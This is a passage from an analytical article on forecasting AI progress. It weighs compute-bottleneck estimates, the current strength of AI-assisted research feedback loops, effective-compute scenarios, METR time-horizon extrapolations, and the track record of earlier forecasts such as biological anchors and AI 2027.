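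The two versions therefore differ on whether useful experiments must grow with the largest models. The first is more accurate if researchers can learn enough from small tests, but the evidence on this is mixed.

The data are too weak to choose between the versions, with only 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption fixes the number of frontier experiments, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong.

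An Epoch AI estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues gives a very different ratio for the same company and year. By that estimate, only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute went to final training runs, so the rest would be nine times as large. A constant error in the ratio would not affect σ, but a change in the ratio over the years would.

The first result is also less secure because it depends on the method used to price compute. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price another way, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but 2.58 is above the threshold of 1 and 0.89 is below it, although the margin of error includes 1.

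Cunningham and colleagues propose a better test, in which laboratories would randomly assign teams different amounts of labour and experimental compute. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling both doubled the rate of progress but doubling the researchers alone added only 10%, compute would be the tighter limit.

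### Davidson's reply

Tom Davidson answers the objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which the publisher describes as a rough research note. He argues that estimates from manufacturing are a poor guide to AI research. They usually come from cases in which the ratio of labour to capital changed by about a factor of two, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of adding more workers, not smarter or faster ones. He cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company became as good as its best.

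Economists tend to find values of σ closer to 1 over longer periods, possibly because companies invent ways of working that suit the inputs they have. Davidson thinks AI researchers could make such changes in days or weeks. They could run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones early, or concentrate on prompts, tools and other improvements that need few chips. He argues that the objection succeeds only if compute limits all of these approaches.

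He also points out that more efficient algorithms let a laboratory run more experiments on the same chips. In Whitfill and Wu's second version, this benefit disappears because the same algorithms make the frontier model more capable, so an experiment near the frontier uses as large a share of the chips as before. Davidson replies that frontier training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips over the past decade. Laboratories can therefore run fewer frontier-sized experiments, yet algorithmic progress does not seem to have slowed.

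This is a good argument against a strict limit, but it is weaker when compute is fixed, because part of that progress depended on larger training runs.

Davidson's best guess is that σ lies between 0.83 and 1, so compute would matter little until research labour had grown about 100,000-fold. He bases this mainly on his judgement, informed by talking to AI researchers, that an unlimited number of perfect researchers could make progress more than ten times as fast, and probably more than 30 times. He gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware.

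### Tadepalli's two conditions

In the simple model, enough weak researchers can match one excellent researcher. Tadepalli rejects this because no number of first-year students would do better AI research than a leading scientist. He divides progress into capability (the share of research tasks that AI can do) and efficiency (how much work a given stock of chips can do on those tasks). In his model, an explosion requires both to improve fast enough.

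Tasks that only people can do eventually limit research output, however much efficiency improves. Suppose AI does 90% of tasks with unlimited computing power. If research needs all tasks in fixed proportions, output can rise at most tenfold. If extra work on some tasks can partly make up for less on others, the limit is higher, about 370× under Tadepalli's central assumption. In either case, output stops growing at the limit until AI takes over more tasks.

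Improving capability alone fails to sustain faster research for a different reason. If AI can do more tasks but its efficiency stays the same, the company has to spread the same computing power over more work. The number of AI researchers doesn't grow, so it cannot make up for ideas becoming harder to find.

Tadepalli calculates a version of r for each condition. For efficiency, he divides the growth of efficiency by the growth of staff at leading laboratories:

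0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

The 0.92 is a weighted average of four estimates. The fall in the price of running models at a fixed score has half the weight, and is 1.17 a year after removing hardware gains. The other three, each with a sixth of the weight, are 0.99 for training language models, 0.92 for computer vision, and 0.09 for gains that don't depend on scale.

For capability, Tadepalli has to estimate how fast the share of work that only humans can do is shrinking:

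1. METR's time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, which is a continuous growth rate of 1.93 a year.
2. Software accounts for about 46% of that growth, or 0.88.
3. Longer tasks make up a shrinking share of all research work. By Tadepalli's fit, the human-only share falls 1.31 times as fast as the horizon grows. That gives 1.16 a year, and means that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work.
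4. He divides by the growth of research staff, 0.86, and by 1 − σ, or 0.39. Here σ is 0.61 and measures how easily one research task can replace another. The result is 3.45.

The evidence that the capability figure is well above 1 is thin. The 1.31 in the third step comes from only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. Including tasks that took more than one hour lowers the 1.31 to 0.52 and the capability figure to about 1.4. If tasks also could not replace each other at all, the capability figure would fall to about 0.5.

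The efficiency figure is so close to 1 that small changes in how it is calculated reverse the conclusion. Leaving out the 0.09 estimate raises the figure to about 1.26, and counting experimental compute as a research input lowers it to 0.80.

### Why 49% is not a probability

Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each input at random from a range based on published estimates. The efficiency figure was greater than 1 in 56% of the simulations, the capability figure in 85%, and both in 49%.

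The 49% is the share of draws that meet the conditions, and it depends on the ranges and weights Tadepalli chose. Without the 0.09 estimate, for example, the share that pass the efficiency condition would rise from 56% to roughly 70%. He also drew the inputs from past data covering different periods, mostly since late 2022 for staff growth and from April 2024 to November 2025 for prices.

The simulations also assume that the model is right. The model leaves out experimental compute, so a result above 1 doesn't answer the compute objection. It also never reaches full automation, and it treats AI that surpasses the best human researchers only as a gain in efficiency. To estimate a probability, a forecaster would have to include the chance that each of these simplifications is wrong.

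Efficiency was the lower of the two figures in 80% of the draws, so it is the more likely obstacle in this model. Knowing the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth met both conditions, while 85% of the fastest fifth did.

### How strong the loop is now

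The calculations of r by Chan and colleagues assume that AI already does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of the loop with people still involved, by multiplying three numbers:

strength = return to research × gain in research effort per capability point × capability points per unit of efficiency

1. They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both grown about 3× a year.
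2. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, a model gains about 6.5 points when compute grows by a factor of e, or 2.7. They assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute.
3. The strength reaches 1 if each point raises research effort by 1/6.5, or about 15%.
4. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in output over a period in which its models improved by 16 points. That is ln 4 / 16, or about 9% a point.

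The loop's strength is therefore now 1 × 0.087 × 6.5, or about 0.56. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop cannot yet sustain an acceleration without more people or chips, but appears to be getting stronger. For instance, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

The conclusion depends heavily on the first number. With Ho and Whitfill's return of 1.89 for language models instead of 1, the strength would be about 1.06. But if staff overestimated their gain and it was only twofold, the strength would be 0.28 with a return of 1 and 0.53 with a return of 1.89.

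Agents also appear to run out of ideas quickly. In a METR test on speeding up the training of a small language model, agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. People kept finding improvements, at about $2,500 of labour for each 1% gain in speed. The loop could therefore produce a spurt of progress on problems that suit AI, then slow down when other parts of the work become the limit.

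Cunningham and colleagues add that an acceleration might be narrow. Agents could become much better at optimising training programs without improving as quickly at work that is harder to check. Software efficiency would then improve faster, but the effect on the wider economy would remain modest.

Chan and colleagues also conclude that the gains from automation have not reached the threshold, though they expect newer systems to be approaching it. They cite Cunningham and colleagues for the current strength of the loop, so their conclusion is not independent support. They argue more broadly that an explosion is possible and serious enough to prepare for, but describe the evidence as preliminary and partly indirect.

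### The slower loops through chips

Improving software is only one way for AI to speed up its own development. Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill (2025) distinguish it from two hardware loops, one in which AI can help design better chips and one in which it can help produce more of them.

| Loop | What improves | Delay before research benefits | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Algorithms, data and training | Hours for a harness, three months or more for a new pre-trained model | Experiments and training time |
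| Chip design | Work done by each chip | Usually several years | Manufacturing and testing |
| Chip production | Number of chips | Years for new factories and power supplies | Construction, power and money |

The time each pass takes matters as much as the size of its gain. Suppose one pass through the software loop takes six months and doubles research capacity, while one pass through the chip design loop takes three years. In six years, the software loop completes 12 passes and the chip design loop completes two. Each chip design pass would have to raise capacity 64-fold to match the software loop's growth.

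The slower loops can still determine whether an acceleration lasts, because they supply the chips that software research may lack. Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (July 2026), as reported by Chan and colleagues, modelled software and hardware research together. They found that automating both fast enough could in principle cause an explosion, even if some tasks remained hard to automate.

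Loops that are too weak on their own can also sustain an acceleration together. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, the strength of the software loop is added to the strengths of the loops that run through the economy. In those loops, better AI brings in revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which improve AI. If the software loop has a strength of 0.56, the others need to contribute 0.44 to bring the total to 1.

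Nobody has measured that contribution. AI companies' revenue has grown about 3× a year, but investors rather than customers fund most of their spending, so that funding could stop growing even if the models kept improving. Local opposition can also slow construction. At least 20 American data-centre projects were cancelled in the first three months of 2026 after residents objected.

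## Building the forecast and testing it

A forecast of AI capability has to combine the growth of compute, the growth of software efficiency and any acceleration from AI's own research. A forecaster can do this in six steps:

1. Choose a measure of capability that the best models have not already topped out, and fix the inference budget and the harness.
2. Project compute year by year, allowing for construction.
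3. Project software efficiency under at least two accounts of what drives it, each fitted to the same past.
4. Multiply the two to get effective compute, and convert the result into capability.
5. Add feedback from AI-assisted research, leaving out whatever the past trend already includes.
6. State a range, and name the assumption that changes it most.

Compute is the easiest part to project over the next two years. An AI data centre takes roughly two years to build, according to Sequoia Capital's *AI in 2026*, an investor's outlook, so most of those opening in that time are already under construction. Changes in spending today mostly affect compute after that. The forecaster also has to estimate how companies will divide their chips among training, experiments and customers.

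### A three-year example

Suppose that in recent years compute has grown 4× a year and software efficiency 3×. These are round, illustrative figures. At least three accounts of software progress fit that past:

- **Steady progress.** Software improves 3× a year whatever happens to compute.
- **Scale-dependent gains.** Improvements that need no extra compute add 1.3× a year, which is Byrnes's rough guess. The other 2.3× comes from using a few methods in ever larger training runs. Since 4^0.6 is 2.3, software efficiency after t years is 1.3^t × (C/C₀)^0.6, where C/C₀ is compute relative to today's.
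- **Experiment-limited research.** Progress depends on how much compute researchers have for experiments, and ideas become harder to find. Setting β to 1 in the growth model gives dS/dt = ln 3 × (C/C₀)^0.79, where S is software efficiency relative to today's. The exponent is ln 3 / ln 4, which makes software grow 3× a year when compute grows 4×.

If compute stays fixed for three years, steady progress of 3× a year raises software efficiency by 3³, or 27×. Under the scale-dependent account, only the improvements that need no extra compute continue, at 1.3× a year, so efficiency rises by 1.3³, or 2.2×. If experiments limit research, efficiency rises by the same amount each year instead of the same proportion, and reaches 1 + 3 ln 3, or 4.3× its starting level.

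The table shows effective compute after three years, relative to today.

| Growth of compute | Compute alone | Steady progress | Experiment-limited | Scale-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1× | 27× | 4.3× | 2.2× |
| 2× a year | 8× | 216× | 75× | 62× |
| 4× a year for two years, then none | 16× | 432× | 302× | 187× |
| 4× a year | 64× | 1,728× | 1,728× | 1,728× |

The last row agrees exactly because all three accounts were fitted to 4× growth. With real data they would nearly agree, and noise would hide the difference. We therefore can't tell from a record of steady compute growth which account is right, even though they differ by a factor of 12 if compute stops growing. At 1.3× a year, software would take more than 12 years to make the 27× gain that steady progress makes in three.

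Construction delays matter because, as the third row shows, effective compute would still rise at least 187-fold if companies stopped expanding their orders today but finished the sites they had begun.

The 2.2× is probably too low as a central estimate, because Byrnes's guess leaves out improvements in data, which researchers could keep making with the same chips. But the estimate of scale-invariant gains from the retraining experiments, about 9% a year, would give an even lower figure of 1.3× over three years.

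The accounts differ more when AI speeds up research. If AI doubles the speed of research from today and compute stays fixed, steady progress gives six years' worth of gains in three years, or 729×. The experiment-limited account gives 7.6× and the scale-dependent one 4.8×. A forecaster who multiplies the growth rate by an estimated research speed-up is assuming steady progress, perhaps unknowingly.

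### From effective compute to a time horizon

To forecast capability from these multiples, a forecaster needs to know how much a model improves as effective compute grows. Whitfill and colleagues estimated this for METR's time horizon using two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the horizon grew roughly in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.454. If effective compute grows 12× a year, the horizon would then grow 3.1× a year, doubling every 7.4 months. This is close to the seven-month doubling time in METR's long-run trend.

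The trend has since sped up. The horizon now doubles every four months, which is 8× a year. With effective compute still growing 12× a year, the exponent would have to be 0.84. The table shows the horizon each exponent gives after three years, starting from one working week.

| Case | Exponent 0.454 | Exponent 0.84 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed compute, scale-dependent gains | 1.4 weeks | 1.9 weeks |
| Fixed compute, experiment-limited research | 1.9 weeks | 3.4 weeks |
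| Fixed compute, steady progress | 4.5 weeks | 16 weeks |
| Compute growing 4× a year, any account | 30 weeks | about 10 years |

Faster software progress could explain the recent trend equally well. If the exponent is still 0.454, software must be improving about 24× a year. Three years at that rate with fixed compute would give a horizon of 78 weeks instead of 16. The forecast for fixed compute therefore runs from about one and a half weeks to a year and a half. This range is not a confidence interval. To give probabilities, a forecaster has to decide how likely each explanation is, and should publish those weights.

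The forecast depends more on the doubling time than on the starting point. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* gives a simple extrapolation from OpenAI's o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes. AI would need eight doublings to reach a horizon of one working month, which at 218 days each would take 4.8 years from o1's release. Halving o1's horizon would add only one doubling, or seven months. Shortening the doubling time to four months would bring the date forward by more than two years.

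*Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* estimates that raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% also delays the forecast, by a few months on the recent trend and by about a year on the long-run one. The post advises against extrapolating either trend much past a time horizon of one working month, because by then AI may be speeding up research and compute growth may be slowing.

### Time horizons if compute growth slows

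Whitfill and colleagues used the experiment-limited account to forecast what a slowdown in compute would do. Their argument has three parts:

1. The horizon depends on effective compute.
2. Software efficiency depends on experimental compute alone. In the long run it grows λ/β times as fast as experimental compute, where λ and β have the same meaning as in the growth model.
3. If training and experiments each take a constant share of research compute, then

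growth of horizon = 0.454 × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute

Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of the horizon. When Whitfill and colleagues added human researchers to the model, halving compute growth slowed the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%, so leaving researchers out makes little difference if their number keeps growing at its recent rate.

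Their test on Llama and Qwen supports the first part of the argument. After they adjusted for models trained on too little or too much data for their size, a single slope explained 95% of the variation within the families, over about four orders of magnitude of compute. But the test is barely relevant to the second part, which determines the forecast for a slowdown. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is debatable and rules out a software-driven intelligence explosion from the start.

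The forecast of future compute is based on OpenAI's spending projections to 2030, as reported by The Information, with growth assumed to continue at its 2029–2030 rate after that. On these figures, compute growth slows from about 2028. A one-month horizon at 50% success arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% success it arrives seven years later than on the simple trend. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period.

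The delays grow if extra compute brings diminishing returns, and it may, since the fitted lines flatten slightly for the largest models. In a version that allows for this, the delay in reaching a 50% horizon of one week is seven years instead of two.

Software's share of past growth is easy to misuse here. Whitfill and colleagues estimate software progress at 3.5× a year, with a 95% interval of 1.9× to 37×. Tadepalli combines this with compute growth of 4.5× a year to get the often-quoted share:

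ln 3.5 / (ln 3.5 + ln 4.5) = 46%

The interval for software progress gives a range of 31% to 71%. If compute stopped growing but software progress stayed steady, the horizon would keep growing at 46% of its old rate. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, however, software progress would also fade, because it relies on a growing supply of compute for experiments.

Recent results suggest that the forecast dates are too late. If the secondhand report of METR's November 2026 update is right, horizons were then about a working week and doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, they would reach a working month around the middle of 2027, about two years earlier than under the trend without a slowdown. The estimated delay could still be right, but it would apply to a faster trend.

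### The AI Futures Model and GATE

Two larger models include more of the ways AI could speed up its own development. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, built the AI Futures Model to predict when AI will automate AI research. Epoch AI built GATE to model how AI automation affects the economy.

| | Whitfill and colleagues | AI Futures Model | GATE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of software progress | Experiments | Coding, research judgement and experiments | Human and AI research, with experiments |
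| Role of experimental compute | The only input | Limits what extra coding can achieve | One of several inputs |
| Hardware delays | Included in the projected compute | Included in the projected compute of the leading company | Rapid growth in investment is costly |
| AI's effect on chip research | None | None | AI takes over part of the work |
| Conversion to capability | Time horizon as a power of effective compute | Effective compute needed to automate coding, set from time horizons | Effective compute needed for human-level AI, based on the human brain |

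The main milestone in the AI Futures Model is the automated coder. An AI company has reached it when it would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. After that point, more coding help adds less and less, because a shortage of chips limits experiments. Further acceleration has to come mainly from AI that chooses better experiments. In the December 2025 version, better research judgement alone made each doubling of research speed take less time than the one before in 38% of simulations. With the median settings, each doubling took 20% longer than the previous one.

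The conversion step has a surprisingly large effect on the model's dates. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its developers, assumes that each doubling of the time horizon takes less effort than the last, because he expects AI to eventually outperform people on tasks of any length. His settings then gave an automated coder in 2029. Assuming instead that every doubling takes the same effort moved the date to 2034, or to 2030 with the recent four-month doubling time. Evidence about compute or research productivity would rarely move the date by five years.

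GATE puts more weight on investment and the rest of the economy. It divides software and hardware research into many tasks and lets AI do more of them as effective compute grows. Tadepalli borrowed GATE's value for substitution between tasks, 0.61 with a range of 0.17 to 0.83. The modellers based that value on estimates for labour and capital in the wider economy, not in research laboratories. With its median settings, GATE predicts human-level AI in 2034.

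The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) has since moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and a later update made the project's forecasts slightly earlier again. Thomas Kwa at METR reduced the model to eight parameters and forecast 99% automation of AI research in about 2032. His version shows that most of the larger model's detail isn't needed to get a date in the early 2030s, but it doesn't confirm that model's main assumptions because it shares them.

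### Where past forecasts went wrong

A forecast can be wrong about compute, software or how effective compute turns into capability. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological-anchors report estimated how much compute it would take to train a system comparable to the human brain, projected when that much would be affordable, and got a median date of about 2050 for transformative AI. In Epoch AI's newsletter, Anson Ho cites the writer Scott Alexander's argument that this date may be more than a decade too late because Cotra underestimated software progress. Ho adds that Cotra's own estimate has since moved to the 2030s.

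Cotra sensibly reduced the measured rate of software progress, partly because developers tune their systems to the benchmarks that researchers use to measure it. But her rate turned out to be too low, and the error had a large effect on the forecast because errors in a growth rate compound. Suppose human-level AI needs a billion times today's effective compute, and physical compute doubles every year. Reaching that level takes about 20 years if software improves 1.4× a year, and under 12 if it improves 3× a year.

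Tom Davidson's 2023 model of AI takeoff, which works in a similar way, gave a date of 2040. Compute and algorithms then both improved faster than he had assumed, and with newer data the model gives the late 2020s or early 2030s. Some of the inputs to the two forecasts were too low, but neither final date has been proved wrong yet.

METR's simple extrapolation from o1 was too low. At one doubling every 218 days, it predicted a horizon of about six hours in November 2026, roughly 23 months after o1's release. The secondhand figure is about a week, more than six times as long. With an exponent of 0.454, extra training compute could explain the whole gap only if it had grown about 60 times more than the old trend implied. There is no evidence of growth on that scale, and GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5. So the error must come mostly from software, including reasoning training,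 or from the conversion to time horizons.

Forecasters have also overestimated the pace of progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI automating its own research and accelerating sharply. The group's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that measurable progress in 2025 ran at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, an event 20 months into the scenario would happen after about 31 months. This conversion is crude because progress in the scenario speeds up over time.

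Much of the shortfall was in how much AI sped up research. The AI Futures Project says it set the figure for early 2025 too high because METR had not yet published a trial in which AI tools slowed developers down. By late 2025, its estimate of the speed-up had only reached the level that *AI 2027* assumed for the start of the year. The group therefore argues that the grade is somewhat harsh, since the speed-up did grow during 2025. AI companies' revenue, by contrast, exceeded the predictions, according to one of the forecasters in a reply on Second Thoughts.

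The forecasting model behind *AI 2027* had larger errors. With one forecaster's median settings, it predicted a superhuman coder, a more demanding milestone than an automated coder, in January 2027. Its replacement gave December 2031. The developers attribute the five-year difference to these changes:

| Change to the model | Delay | Type of error |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller gains from AI-assisted research | about 2 years | Software |
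| Experimental compute added as an input | about 1 year | Software |
| Slower growth of compute and staff | about 1 year | Compute and labour |
| New settings, mostly for the growth of time horizons | about 1 year | Conversion to capability |

Part of the two-year change came from correcting an assumption that doubling the speed of research would permanently double the growth rate of software efficiency. The same mistake turned 27× into 729× in the three-year example. The group has since moved its dates earlier again, so the correction may have gone too far.

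Short-range forecasts have recently been too cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and experienced forecasters, judges from recent benchmark results that its median expert substantially underestimates progress. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), a forecaster who works at METR reports that her software-engineering predictions of 14 January 2026 looked much too conservative a month later. Both cases concern capability scores, which combine all three kinds of error, so we can't tell from the results alone which kind the forecasters made.

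Grading a forecast is more useful when the forecast gives each part separately. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, which argued that human-level AI was plausible by 2027, added up orders of magnitude from compute and from algorithms, so a reviewer could check each source of growth a year later. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of the essay's main predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. The wrong prediction was that open models would fall behind. It depended on how quickly methods spread between companies, so a forecast of the best models could be accurate even if this prediction was wrong.

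### Signs of a bad forecast

Some weaknesses are visible before any result comes in:

- **Independent trends over a long period.** Genewein and colleagues argue that even if investment stopped growing, better chips and algorithms would cut the cost of a fixed AI workload at least 4× a year. A $1 billion workload would then cost just under $1,000 after ten years. If algorithmic gains depended on investment and fell to 1.3× a year, hardware gains of 1.5× would bring the cost down only to about $1.3 million.
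- **A rate measured for something else.** Catch-up rates such as 16× a year, and falls in the price of running a model, do not measure how fast the best models improve.
- **Feedback counted twice.** A trend from 2025 and 2026 already includes whatever help AI gave researchers in those years. Only additional help should raise the projected rate.
- **Announced compute treated as installed compute.** Companies can delay or cancel the projects they announce.
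- **A short trend extended without a reason.** The faster growth in time horizons since 2024 coincided with a rapid expansion of reinforcement learning, which companies cannot keep up for long.
- **No allowance for the model being wrong.** Eli Lifland, who also works on the AI Futures Model, got a median of late 2030 for an automated coder from his own settings. He moved his personal forecast to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown errors and possible data shortages, and extended the late end of his range from 2062 to 2085.
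- **Nothing to check before the final date.** A forecast for 2035 should also give figures for compute, software efficiency and capability in 2027 and 2028, so that readers can find out which part is failing while there is still time to correct it.
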